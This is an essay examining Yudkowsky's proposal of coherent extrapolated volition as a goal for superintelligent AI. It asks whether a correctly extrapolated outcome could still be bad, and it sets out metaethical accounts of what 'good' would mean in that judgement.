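# Could the Coherent Extrapolated Volition of Humankind Turn Out Bad, and by What Standard?

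## What coherent extrapolated volition is, and the worry about its outcome

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposed goal for a superintelligent AI, a machine far better than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it in 2004 at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The machine would work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were. It would then act on those wishes, so far as they agree, rather than on a moral code someone had written for it.

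Coherent extrapolated volition is attractive because it doesn't require programmers to give an AI the right list of moral principles, which Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, thought nobody would manage. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives, so a list of ten principles omits nearly all of them, and an AI that followed the list might keep people from harm by restricting their liberty. Moral opinion also changes, sometimes for the better. Many people once thought slavery was normal, and some practice of today may look as bad to our descendants. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement on a reference site about AI, gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who would have told a superintelligence to aim at glorious deaths in battle. They could instead have told it to find out what they would think after correcting their moral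 mistakes, which they could not have listed themselves.

Yudkowsky also had a political motive. He held that programmers deserve no larger vote on the future than anyone else, and he wanted to give people no reason to fight over the first superintelligence. People who disagree about the answer may still accept the same question. Arbital compares them to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree on how to settle the dispute.

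### Decisions and volitions

Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what a person would want if their mistakes were corrected. He introduced the term with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. So his volition is for box B, even though he decided on box A. A friend who knows where the diamond is and gives him box A does what he asked without helping him.

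Yudkowsky gave several accounts of what went wrong when Fred chose the box without the diamond: Fred will be disappointed, he will later wish he had chosen otherwise, he wanted whichever box held the diamond all along, and he would have picked box B if he had known the diamond was there. All of these accounts favor box B, so in this case it hardly matters which one defines volition. They can give different answers in harder cases. If a choice will change Fred's tastes, he may be content afterwards with something he would have refused had he known what it would do to him. The 2004 text relies mostly on what Fred would choose if he knew, but it also relies a good deal on predictable regret.

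Yudkowsky calls the procedure for getting from Fred's brain to Fred's volition a dynamic. Extrapolation means working out what a person would want after stated changes, such as more knowledge or more time to think. Calling a process extrapolation doesn't guarantee that it finds Fred's volition, since someone could give that name to a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and reads an answer from the movement of its leaves. Some extrapolations are also longer than the one with the boxes. Suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and the question is what code an AI should run. He would need years of education and answers to moral questions he cannot yet pose, and the various people he might become would probably write different code. Even so, Fred's present wishes bear on the question, since he would not want a machine that turned the solar system into paperclips.

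Yudkowsky used three quantities, which he admitted were ad hoc, to describe how extrapolating a person's wishes can go wrong. Spread is unpredictability, as when the best prediction is perhaps a 30 per cent chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would not want the banana if he got it but would complain indignantly if he didn't get it. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. At short distance, he would agree as soon as he heard the explanation. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the conclusion looked obvious. At long distance, he would find it incomprehensible.

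### The definition, clause by clause

Yudkowsky defined coherent extrapolated volition, in terms he called poetic, as what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, if they were closer to their own idea of who they should be, and if they had "grown up farther together". The people in question are all humans now alive, a group known as the extrapolation base. The definition also limits which of these wishes the AI may act on.

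"Knowing more" extends the example of the boxes to every relevant fact. "Thinking faster" covers a person who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but who would see and prefer a simpler way after another week's thought. Yudkowsky says he arbitrarily broadened this clause to include thinking better as well as faster.

The clause about the people we wish we were brings a person's wishes about their own character into the extrapolation. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve, and says that Steve hurts others and must be stopped. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind would find that he hates Steve and has made up these reasons. It would also find that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and that this hope would deepen as he matured. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky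 leaves the killing out of Fred's volition, and he describes the extrapolation as medium distance. Steve is spared because of Fred's wish about himself, not because Fred learns something new about Steve. If Fred were content to hate Steve, this clause would not change what he wants. Yudkowsky distinguishes the "human", what people are, from the "humane", what they, being human, wish they were, and he wants the AI to find the humane.

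Growing up further together means that the AI should model how people argue with and influence one another, rather than treat each person as deciding in isolation. Yudkowsky hoped that some of these social forces make people kinder. He allowed that the extrapolation might leave out some of those that don't, as not worth following, such as the search for the most appealing trash-talk television.

The AI acts only where the extrapolation converges. If humanity's course depends on decisions that people have not yet made, it leaves the options open and waits for them to decide. Wishes must also cohere, which means that many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, without much spread or muddle, and that no strong disagreement counters them. Strength and clarity matter as well as numbers, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by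 10 per cent. The CEV entry on the wiki of LessWrong, a forum, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that the word "coherent" does not guarantee that extrapolated wishes will cohere, but restricts the AI to the parts that do. If nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, but people would never agree on pizza toppings, the AI would keep people from being turned into paperclips and would not act on toppings.

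The two remaining clauses apply the definition to itself. People's wishes determine which of their desires and traits the extrapolation should take into account, and the procedure may rewrite or replace itself if people turn out to want that.

It should also take less consensus to rule out a narrow range of futures than to steer into one. Yudkowsky imagined an 80 per cent probability that our far-future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody now alive could follow. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Distance, spread and muddle therefore weaken the case for doing something faster than they weaken the case for preventing something. The reason seems to be that a mistaken veto usually leaves people other ways forward, while a mistaken command may not.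 If the overall uncertainty is too great, the AI calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down.

### A first procedure, and what became obsolete

Yudkowsky meant CEV as an initial dynamic, the first procedure that the programmers set running, and not as a constitution for the future. The procedure is meant to determine what arrangement humanity wants, which might be a different AI, a legislature or something nobody has thought of. The programmers then do not have to get everything right the first time, as long as their procedure is good enough to find a better one.

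Yudkowsky had separate ideas about what a finished society would need, which he called a "Nice Place to Live". One was a small set of background rules that any person could learn, in place of a machine that optimizes every detail of individual lives. He kept these ideas out of the initial dynamic because they were guesses, and because some of them are hard to undo. His main example was starting with an AI that gives each person his own extrapolated wish. No collective wish could then ever revise the rules by which those individuals interact, so any mistake in the rules would be permanent. People who start with a collective wish can still move to an individual arrangement if they want one.

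Yudkowsky corrected his own handling of this distinction in the 2004 text, where he announced, "This essay is already obsolete!" and complained that this time it had taken only two days. The correction was narrower than that announcement suggests, and it gave rise to a persistent story that he disowned the proposal almost at once. He had conflated the requirements on an initial dynamic with those on a pleasant society, and he now assigned the rules about coherence and influence to the latter. He feared that such rules in a first procedure would create inertia and make it too hard for people to agree on replacing the programmers' early attempt. He thought a sufficiently strong win should be able to rewrite the procedure entirely.

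The correction bears on whether the outcome could be bad, because the rules giving extra weight to "no" were optional and so could not be the design's chief protection against a terrible result. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky allowed them into the initial dynamic only if they did not obstruct improvement.

### How the proposal has fared since

Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that he might scrap CEV entirely the following year. He kept it, but as a more distant goal. Arbital presents it as the ideal thing to do with a superintelligence for people who are extremely confident that they can make it pursue the goal they intend, even a very complicated one. In Arbital's short definition, people know everything the AI knows, consider all the arguments, and have perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. The definition omits the earlier clause about growing up together.

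On this account, CEV is a bad aim for a first attempt. It would send an AI on an open-ended mission without supervision, the goal refers back to itself, and even terms like "know more" seem complicated and value-laden. Because there may be twenty years or less to prepare, Arbital recommends first building a Task AGI, a system that carries out a limited job, and using it to get out of immediate danger. CEV would then be something everyone could agree in advance to do next, perhaps with a second AI. In a note he added in 2023, Yudkowsky went further, writing that humans at their present level of intelligence probably should not try to implement CEV, even with a long time to deliberate.

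He has not withdrawn it as an ideal. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superintelligence. *Aligned to whom?*, part of the book's online supplement, describes CEV as their "own stab" at the question of whose values an AI should serve. They say they like the idea but consider it mostly a distraction at present, because nobody can yet get any particular goal into an AI and arguing over which goal is best might hinder an agreement to halt development. They also grant that CEV may be the wrong approach.

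Other writers often use the term loosely. The pseudonymous blogger Towards Keeperhood (2026), in *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?*, observes that CEV "isn't crisply specified yet" and often serves as a placeholder for whatever indirect description of human values turns out to be right. The story of the disavowal came up again in the comments on that post, where one reader claimed that hardly anyone defends CEV any more. Another replied that he and many others would be happy to, and the first conceded the point. The LessWrong wiki had helped spread the story by saying that Yudkowsky considered CEV obsolete almost immediately. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, last revised on 17 April 2026, no longer contains that sentence.

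### Three ways to fail

An attempt at CEV could fail because the AI computes something other than CEV. In Yudkowsky's example of such a failure, developers train an AI to make humans smile, and it covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces. This kind of failure is possible with any goal, but more likely with a complicated one.

Coherent extrapolated volition could also fail because people's wishes do not cohere. Yudkowsky accepted that there might be nothing that humanity can be said to want, and he forbade any attempt to force an agreement that does not exist. The programmers might try another plausible definition of "want", but if that failed too, the AI should give up. Arbital is more optimistic, arguing that if an algorithm found no coherent wish even to avoid being eaten by a paperclip-making machine, it would more likely contain a silly definition than have discovered something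 about humanity. If the AI shuts down as designed, the project fails but people are no worse off.

LessWrong lists much the same two difficulties, implementation and convergence, as the main problems with CEV. The worry about CEV's outcome is that it could be bad even without these problems. People's extrapolated wishes could cohere, and the AI could read them correctly and carry them out, but the result could still be something that should never have happened. Yudkowsky raised this worry when he asked what would happen if the procedure worked "as designed, but not as planned". He conceded that it had the theoretical power to do "arbitrarily awful things", for instance if most people proved selfish at heart. He considered appointing a Last Judge, a person who would look once at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

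Neither of the main texts dismisses the worry by treating every bad result as proof that the extrapolation went wrong. That defence would succeed only by making "extrapolated correctly" mean "extrapolated to something good". Yudkowsky thought that anyone who adjusts CEV to make sure it comes out "right" may as well abandon it, and Arbital describes a case in which any reasonable extrapolation leads most people to endorse something dreadful.

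Calling the outcome dreadful requires a standard to judge it by. Metaethics is the part of philosophy concerned with what sort of property goodness is, rather than with which things are good. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives one answer, that a person who asks what is right is asking what he himself would want after extrapolation.

A person's present standard is what he values now, and his reflective standard is what he would value after extrapolation. A stance-independent standard would hold regardless of what anyone wanted, even after ideal reflection.

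Yudkowsky was certain that something in the future would horrify people alive today, no matter how well things went. Their horror would count against the outcome by their present standards. It would not settle whether they would still condemn that future once they understood it, or whether it would be bad even if they didn't.

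## Judging the outcome by one person's standards

People who distrust coherent extrapolated volition often distrust other people. If much of humanity is cruel or selfish, it seems reckless to build a machine that carries out what humanity wants, even what it would want with much more knowledge. Yudkowsky stated the rudest form of this objection, which is that everyone else in the world is a rotten bastard, and answered it by asking what they were being compared to.

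His answer has four steps.

1. Anyone who calls other people rotten, or an imagined future horrible, is applying some criterion.
2. The criterion comes from that person's own mind, so at least one human brain contains it.
3. Extrapolation works on the part of the mind that applies the criterion. When someone pictures a ghastly future and recoils, the recoil shows what he wants, and the picture does not.
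4. The extrapolation therefore has access to the judgement that the objector fears it will lack.

Yudkowsky used the same reasoning against a proposed fix, extrapolating people's compassion but not their hatred. Anyone who proposes this judges compassion to be better than hatred. That judgement is part of their wish to be a better person, and the extrapolation already takes such wishes into account.

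The argument works against someone who thinks human minds contain nothing good, because he can't explain his own disgust. It is much weaker against someone who thinks that he is decent and most other people are not. It shows that one human has a standard, but not that other people share it or that his disgust would last as he learned and matured. Even if it did last, it might not survive being combined with the wishes of billions of others.

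Yudkowsky saw at least part of this gap. Christian Rovner, one of his questioners, worried that CEV might let a majority coerce a minority. Yudkowsky replied that Rovner believed in rights that hold whatever anyone thinks of them, and that an AI could learn of such a right only by examining people who perceive it. If most people's extrapolated selves did not perceive it, the majority might win. He also admitted that having a criterion doesn't mean anything better is available, since "we could just be screwed".

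### When the present and extrapolated selves disagree

A person's judgment of the outcome may depend on whether he uses his present standards or his reflective ones, which are those of his extrapolated self. If the AI extrapolated only him, his extrapolated self would approve of the result almost by definition. When the AI extrapolates all of humanity, his extrapolated self may be in the minority, so the outcome can be good by both standards, bad by both, or good by either one alone.

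| | His extrapolated self approves | His extrapolated self recoils |
|---|---|---|
| **His present self approves** | Support the outcome | Hold off, and find out what he has missed |
| **His present self recoils** | Ask for an explanation before resisting or giving in | Oppose the outcome, or bargain for a better one |

If both selves approve, the person has about as much assurance as his own standards can give him. That assurance is weaker if the process that changed him also produced his approval. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how hard it would be to reach a very good future, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) point out that future people could engineer their own preferences, and their children's, until a mediocre world satisfied them.

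A person cannot tell from his feelings that his extrapolated self would be horrified by something he now approves of. Yudkowsky listed sending children to school among the possible present-day counterparts to slavery. He wrote that if people would predictably scream later, the rules should change now. In this case the person has good reason to wait, because he already cares about not doing something he would come to regard as a crime.

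Deciding what to do is harder when a person's present self recoils from an outcome that their extrapolated self approves. Fred's request for the wrong box is an easy case because he will change his mind as soon as he sees where the diamond is. When his extrapolated self is further from his present self, an explanation may not persuade him, and he then has to decide whether to trust a conclusion he can't follow. Yudkowsky thought that a human helper should never override Fred if he has heard the argument and still disagrees, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky allowed a superintelligence more latitude because he expected it to extrapolate more reliably and to lack the human tendency to meddle in other people's lives for their own good.

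Readers of Brian Tomasik's essay *CEV*, a utilitarian critique of the proposal, argued about the same case. One compared extrapolated values to the most nourishing diet for a person, which may not be the one he enjoys. Another objected that a dieter puts up with dull food because he already values his health, whereas someone who dislikes his extrapolated values may have no present value that gives him a reason to accept them. The objection seems right about a person who doesn't care about being wrong. But many people want to find out when they are wrong, which gives them a reason to consider what their extrapolated selves value.

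When both selves recoil from the outcome, nobody can tell the person that he would think better of it if he understood it. He can refuse to help bring it about. He may still accept it if every realistic alternative is worse, but that depends on the alternatives rather than on his values.

### How much shock proves

In practice a person can judge only by his present reaction and has to guess what his extrapolated self would think. Yudkowsky argued that shock is a poor guide, and imagined showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended. Other viewers would be horrified that federal law forced on every state what they regarded as a few white people's opinion that black people were people. Even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that.

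If Yudkowsky is right that even an excellent future would contain something that horrifies us, then our horror is only weak evidence that a future is bad. Suppose a viewer has a 99 per cent chance of finding something horrifying in a good distant future and a 100 per cent chance in a bad one. His horror should then multiply the odds that the future is bad by 100/99, an increase of only about 1 per cent.

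This example is persuasive partly because its readers live after the change and share the later values. A Berliner of 1925 would also have recoiled at the Berlin of 1942, and he would have been right. Yudkowsky's list of future changes that might shock us includes the end of private property and legal rape. Many readers can imagine coming to accept the first but not the second.

The viewer's horror should count for less if it depends on a false belief, or on a feeling he would be glad to lose, as Fred would be glad to lose his hatred of Steve. It should count for more if he sees unwilling victims and can't think of any fact that would make their treatment acceptable. Even this test is fallible, since many people in 1800 would have said that no fact could reconcile them to interracial marriage.

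### Which extrapolated self?

The table assumes that each person has a single extrapolated self, but a person may have several. Suppose that Ruth would become a strict pacifist if she studied the history of war before moral philosophy, but would accept some wars if she studied them in the opposite order. These two later Ruths know the same facts and have heard the same arguments. If one approves of an outcome that the other finds monstrous, Ruth can't use the table to judge it until she knows which of them to consult.

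Ruth could choose between the two later Ruths by giving both of them more information. That would help if either was relying on a mistake about the world, but it might not help if they weigh the same considerations differently. She could instead ask which course of study she trusts now, but she may have no settled opinion, and further study might correct any opinion she does have. Asking the later Ruths is no better, because each will probably recommend the education that produced her.

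Yudkowsky pointed out that this last method is circular. One can't ask what definition of "flongy" a person would choose if they were flongier, because the question already uses the word being defined. The extrapolation has to start from the person's current self. One can ask what definition of wisdom they would choose if they knew more and thought faster, and then ask the resulting wiser person to improve on it.

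This procedure avoids the circularity, but it doesn't guarantee that every path of development leads to the same answer. Its first step also relies on the present self's judgement. In the 2004 design, disagreement among the people Ruth might become would count as spread, and the AI would be slow to act on any one of their answers.

Ruth can reason in much the same way. If nearly all of the people she might plausibly become would recoil from an outcome, she has a strong reason to oppose it, even if they disagree about everything else. If they divide evenly, there is no single answer to what she would want on reflection, and she has to decide which of them to listen to. Her present values then matter a good deal, as they do if a later self becomes too strange for her to understand. Yudkowsky could imagine handing the world to a volition he couldn't understand, but he wanted an understandable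 reason for doing so.

### Worse than what?

People who call the same outcome bad may also be comparing it with different things. One may mean that it is worse than human extinction, another that it is worse than the world today, and a third that it is far worse than what humanity could have achieved. These complaints need different responses.

Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish them with a scale on which human extinction has a value of 0 and the best feasible future has a value of 1. They define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future has a value of 0.3 if getting it for certain is as good as a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction. They call a future "mostly-great" if it scores at least 0.5, and a "eutopia" if it scores at least 0.9.

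A future can be wonderful and still score very low on this scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all very happy and free to live almost as they like, who have replaced war with bargaining. Nearly everyone today might approve of it. But on some moral views, value grows in proportion to the resources a civilization puts to good use. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on such a view even an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible.

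They also offer a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. Because the factors are multiplied, a single bad one can ruin a future that does well on all the rest. With five factors, the average future scores about 0.03, and even a future better than three quarters of the others scores only about 0.034.

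The model can't represent a future worse than extinction, because numbers between 0 and 1 never multiply to less than 0. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a forum response, calls this a major mistake, since humanity could easily produce futures of negative value. Allowing negative factors would not fix this, because two negative factors would multiply to a positive value. It makes more sense to count good and bad things separately and add them up, which Moorhouse and MacAskill consider elsewhere in their essay.

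The opposite mistake is to read a low score as a bleak future. A comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against picturing low-scoring futures as barren or neutral, since our own world with all the harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could.

How good today's world seems as a baseline depends on a person's moral outlook. Moorhouse and MacAskill list religious, conservative, environmentalist and socialist outlooks, among others, on which the present world is already a moral catastrophe, for different reasons. None of these outlooks necessarily implies that extinction would be better. But two people who both say an outcome would be worse than today may disagree about how good today is.

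Someone deciding whether to support CEV may worry that the outcome might fall far below the best possible. That gives him a reason to look for a better procedure, but no reason to prefer extinction. If he thinks the outcome would be worse than extinction, he has reason to prevent it even if he has no better procedure.

### Tomasik and the paperclips

Tomasik took seriously the possibility of an outcome worse than extinction. People often asked him why he didn't trust CEV to lead to the right response to possible vast suffering among wild animals or simulated minds. He answered that CEV would almost certainly never happen, because armies and companies would build AI to serve their own values, and that he would probably dislike the result if it did happen.

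He welcomed a reasonable extrapolation of his own values, but objected that "humanity's values are not my values". Some people want to spread life through the universe however much suffering it brings. Some want to create new universes in laboratories because it would be cool, and others want members of other religions to suffer eternal torture. He hoped that some of these wishes would fade as people learned what they involved, but he expected others to last. He gave abortion as an example of a dispute in which people on both sides have thought long and hard and still disagree.

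He therefore suggested that CEV might be bad on balance if it reduced the chance of an AI turning everything into paperclips. Such an AI would destroy nearly all that most people value, but it might leave far less suffering than a future shaped by humanity's extrapolated wishes, though he didn't claim to know that it would.

A commenter pointed out that this comparison depends on how Tomasik weighs suffering against happiness. Tomasik appears to have replied that he cares a lot about suffering, a little about happiness and not at all about anything else. Suppose a future contains 100 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering. Someone who weighs the two equally scores it 99. Someone who counts a unit of suffering a thousand times as heavily scores it minus 900, and would prefer an empty universe.

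Such a person need not be making a factual mistake, and if he would keep these weights after extrapolation, both his present self and his extrapolated self would recoil from the outcome. If Yudkowsky asks what he is comparing the outcome with, he can answer that he is comparing it with a universe that contains less suffering.

In a later update, Tomasik wrote that as of 2013–2014 he had become more sympathetic to the spirit of CEV and to compromise among people with different values. He remained apprehensive about the conclusions a CEV might reach, but thought that cooperation means giving up some of what one wants so as not to end up with nothing. His view of the alternatives seems to have changed more than his values did.

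### Why not extrapolate only oneself?

If the objector judges the outcome by his own standard, he might ask why the AI should extrapolate anyone else's wishes. By his own reflective standard, a world that follows his extrapolated wishes can't be worse than one that follows a compromise. If he cares about other people, his extrapolated wishes will already include their welfare, to the degree he would endorse. One commenter on Tomasik's essay said he would prefer his own extrapolated values to control the universe, though he didn't expect this to happen.

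Yudkowsky answered with a story about al-Qaeda programmers who are brilliant enough to build a safe superintelligence. They keep all of al-Qaeda's moral views but fear ruining the future of Islam through their own error. So they ask what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew who was building a superintelligence. One of them suggests telling him to study the Qur'an and carry out what he finds there, but he would never take that advice. They need a rule that he could accept and that would also rescue him from errors he doesn't know he is making. Their best argument to him would be that he would want them to follow the same rule.

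Yudkowsky asked what advice he would give to Islamist terrorists building an AI, and resolved to follow it himself. He thought they would tell him to extrapolate his wishes instead of trusting his present self. They would also tell him to include the wishes of everyone in the world, since they couldn't persuade him to include only Muslims.

The advice to extrapolate and the advice to include everyone have different justifications. The fear of unknown error is a good reason to extrapolate, but a person can correct his own errors by extrapolating only himself. The case for including everyone else comes from the rule that nobody may write his own name into the advice. Yudkowsky applied that rule to Dennis, an imaginary man who thinks it only fair that he should own the world. Under the rule, Dennis can't name himself, and no one else has a reason to name him.

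A critic can reject the rule. He knows who he is, and he may have good reasons to think his values are better than al-Qaeda's. He can want al-Qaeda to include everyone without doing so himself, because his choice won't affect theirs. Al-Qaeda's programmers would say the same about him, so his argument won't persuade them, but he could still be right about whose values are better.

Yudkowsky's other answer was that taking control of everyone's future is a rotten way to behave. He described CEV as "just my attempt not to be a jerk". He considered that he might turn out to be among the 5 per cent of people whose philosophies lead to pure libertarianism, and might have thrown away his one chance to free humanity, but he decided he could live with that.

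This is a serious reason for someone who already cares about fairness, even if nobody could stop him from taking control. But a person who expects CEV to permit enormous suffering may reasonably think that preventing that suffering matters more than fairness. Tomasik rejected the idea that CEV is the right way to settle ethical disputes, partly because choosing whose minds to include already depends on somebody's values.

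Yudkowsky also connected an argument from self-interest with the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both betray than if they both cooperate. Projects that each try to impose their own values may race one another and neglect safety. A commenter on Tomasik's essay thought the danger of such a race far outweighed almost any slight difference in values.

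Made-up numbers show when this argument works. Suppose Ruth gives a world run on her own extrapolated wishes a value of 1, a world run on any rival's wishes 0.2, and a disaster that ends in paperclips 0. Suppose also that there are ten equally strong projects, including hers, and that a race among them has a 30 per cent chance of disaster. Racing is then worth 0.7 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.2. If she values CEV at 0.4, she should prefer it to racing.

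Now suppose she thinks, as Tomasik sometimes does, that paperclips would be better than most human futures. She gives both CEV and her rivals' worlds a value of minus 0.5. Racing is worth about minus 0.25, so she prefers to race, because she doesn't share everyone else's fear of the paperclip outcome. The argument also fails if she is so far ahead that she has no rivals to bargain with. Fairness is then her only reason to include anyone else.

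Even where cooperation would benefit her, she needs some assurance that the others will cooperate too. Some people argue that those who reason alike will choose alike, so by cooperating she in effect brings about the cooperation of others. Tomasik doubted this, saying he could "almost guarantee" that if he began working toward CEV, the other people trying to shape the future would not suddenly join him. An enforceable agreement would give her more assurance, but CEV doesn't supply one.

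### No authority over those who disagree

Philip Sutton, another questioner, asked what should happen if someone disagrees with the CEV. Yudkowsky thought it silly for a person to argue with his own extrapolated volition, because he would be inventing objections to where he would otherwise have ended up. However, a person who disagreed with humanity's extrapolated volition might have missed something, he wrote, or his own extrapolated self might disagree with everyone else's, or the extrapolation might be wrong.

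"A CEV has no moral authority", Yudkowsky wrote, unless someone is foolish enough to regard it as a god. He felt no obligation to move his opinions toward it. He also said he would refuse to help people get some things even if their extrapolated wishes for them were coherent, and he thought a CEV should refuse as well.

Yudkowsky did speak of a right answer elsewhere in the essay, but he meant the answer he himself would give if he knew more and had grown up further with other people. So on his account, a person whose extrapolated self would still condemn the outcome is not mistaken, even if nearly everyone else's extrapolated self approves of it.

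## What "good" would have to mean for the outcome to be bad

Suppose the AI extrapolates humanity's volition correctly and finds that nearly everyone wants forests and seas on a million other planets, full of wild animals that starve, fall ill and eat one another as they do on Earth. Ruth sees the plan and says, "Humanity's CEV is bad." Whether she is right depends partly on facts about animals and people and partly on what she means by "bad".

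"Good" might mean what humanity would want on reflection, and "bad" what it would reject. The words might instead refer to the speaker's own reflective standard, or to one that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. Or they might express approval and disapproval without describing anything, as expressivists hold. How we should judge Ruth's sentence depends on which account we accept, and sometimes on what her own extrapolated self would think.

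| What "good" means | Her extrapolated self approves, like everyone else's | Her extrapolated self recoils |
|---|---|---|
| **What humanity would want on reflection** | She contradicts herself | She contradicts herself |
| **What the speaker would want on reflection** | She is wrong | She is right |
| **What meets a stance-independent standard** | She may be right | She may be right |
| **Nothing; the word expresses approval** | Her sentence makes sense, though she would later drop it | Her sentence makes sense, and she would stand by it |

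### Four verdicts on one sentence

If "good" means what humanity would want on reflection, Ruth contradicts herself when she calls a correct result bad, because she is saying that humanity would reject what it would accept. She can still object that the AI made an error, or that its rules for combining wishes misrepresent what humanity wants.

This consequence is strange because people who argue about whether CEV could turn out bad seem to be debating a real question, unlike people arguing about whether a bachelor could be married. The philosopher G. E. Moore built a general argument on this kind of observation in 1903. If "good" simply meant "what we would want on reflection", it would be trivial to ask whether what we would want on reflection is good. The question isn't trivial, so the two phrases don't mean the same thing. Arbital's reply, in defense of the version that refers to the speaker,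 is that two things can be identical even if it takes long thought to see it. That is fair, since a child can doubt that there are infinitely many prime numbers without misunderstanding the word "prime". But anyone who tells Ruth that she is wrong in this way needs to give her an argument for the identity, not just a definition.

If "good" refers to the speaker's reflective standard, Ruth's sentence is a factual claim about her extrapolated self, and we could settle it with a good enough model of her. She is in effect making a prediction about that self, so she may be sure of it now and still be wrong.

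If goodness is stance-independent, the forests could be bad even if everyone's extrapolated self approved of them, including Ruth's. How likely this is depends on whether understanding moral facts motivates people to act on them. Extrapolated people know whatever the AI knows, including any moral facts it can discover. Some moral realists, who believe in such facts, think nobody could fully understand that something is good and remain unmoved. In that case, a sufficiently thorough extrapolation would bring people's wishes into line with morality. Other realists think a person could know exactly what he ought to do and not care. Extrapolated humanity might then see that the forests are wrong and order them anyway. If neither humans nor AIs can detect moral facts, Ruth's sentence may still be true, but she has no way of finding out.

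If moral words only express attitudes, Ruth is expressing her opposition to the forests when she calls them bad. She needs no theory to oppose them, and no definition can make her opposition contradictory. She can even say that the forests would still be bad if she came to like them, because she can oppose a future in which she likes them. It is less clear why she should worry about being mistaken. An expressivist can reply that this worry is another attitude, a preference for being guided by someone who has seen more. If Ruth has that preference, she will want to know what her extrapolated self would say, but the meaning of "bad" doesn't require her to ask if she lacks it.

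### Yudkowsky's account of rightness

Yudkowsky ties rightness to the speaker's reflective standard. According to Arbital, "right" refers to a fixed standard for each person at each moment, the one that would result from extrapolating that person as she is at that moment. Arbital calls this standard a logical constant. Like the answer to a very long sum, it has a definite value even though nobody has worked it out.

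Let b be Ruth's mind today and E the procedure that extrapolates a mind. E(b) is a standard that ranks possible worlds as better or worse. When Ruth says "right", she means right by E(b). She doesn't know all of E(b), so she can have false beliefs about what is right and can correct them.

Now suppose someone offers Ruth a pill that would make her want to kill people. Taking it would give her a different mind, b\*, and E(b\*) might favor killing. On Yudkowsky's version of the theory, she should still judge the pill by E(b), because she is asking the question today. By that standard, a world in which she kills people is bad, whatever she would think of it in that world. The pill changes the world she is judging but not the standard, so after taking it she would simply want to do something other than what is right. A careless version of the theory would use E(b\*) to judge what she does after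 taking the pill, which would let her reason that the pill is harmless because killing would then be right.

The same reasoning applies if someone puts the drug in the water supply and everyone then wants to kill. Ruth can truthfully say today that killing would still be wrong. But an AI built to carry out CEV might act very differently depending on whether it extrapolated people as they were before or after the drug. An AI that could influence people before it read their minds would raise the same problem.

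Arbital uses the example of counting apples to explain how a standard can depend on a mind in one way but not in another. Six apples on a table have no tags marked "6", but there are still six when someone miscounts them or nobody is looking. A pill that made everyone see seven wouldn't add an apple. If humans had evolved to do something other than counting, their brains would compute something else, but the number of apples would be the same. A person could still learn how many grains of sand are on a beach by asking a superintelligence what he would conclude if he knew everything it knew and could think very fast. In the same way, if a trustworthy AI told Ruth that after long thought she wouldn't want to eat cows, she would learn something about whether eating them is right.

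Arbital offers this comparison as an alternative to the idea that good things have an irreducible property of goodness, like an invisible tag. Arbital argues that there are no such tags, that brains couldn't perceive them if there were, and that nobody would have an obvious reason to care about them. Switching the tags also wouldn't seem to make murder good.

Arbital classes the theory as a form of moral realism because the theory holds that there is a fact about whether an act is right. The standard still isn't stance-independent. Although E(b) would stay the same if Ruth's desires changed tomorrow, her word "right" refers to E(b) only because of the mind she has today.

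Yudkowsky also doesn't expect moral truths to persuade every intelligent being. An AI that wants only paperclips can follow all of Ruth's arguments and keep making paperclips without reasoning incorrectly. It doesn't disagree with her about what is right, because it isn't trying to do what is right. Arbital calls it dangerous to say that any reasonable mind would see that paperclips are pointless, because AI developers who believed this might expect AIs to behave well by default.

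Yudkowsky's answer protects Ruth better from a pill she might take tomorrow than from one she has already taken. Suppose someone slipped the pill into her tea last night. Her mind is now b\*, so when she says "right" this morning, the word refers to E(b\*). If E(b\*) favors killing, her statement that killing is right is true. Extrapolation might remove the urge to kill, because if she learned about the tea and still objected to being drugged, she would discount that urge. But if the pill also made her glad to have taken it, the urge would probably survive. Propaganda or a cruel upbringing can work like a slow version of this pill, and such influences have probably affected most people to some degree.

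### When both speakers are right

Ruth's neighbor Omar likes the forests and says humanity's CEV is good. Suppose his extrapolated self would still like them and hers would still recoil. On Yudkowsky's account, both speak truly and neither contradicts the other, just as Ruth's "I'm hungry" wouldn't contradict Omar's "I'm not". But anyone overhearing them would think at most one could be right. This is the usual objection to theories that tie the meaning of moral words to the speaker.

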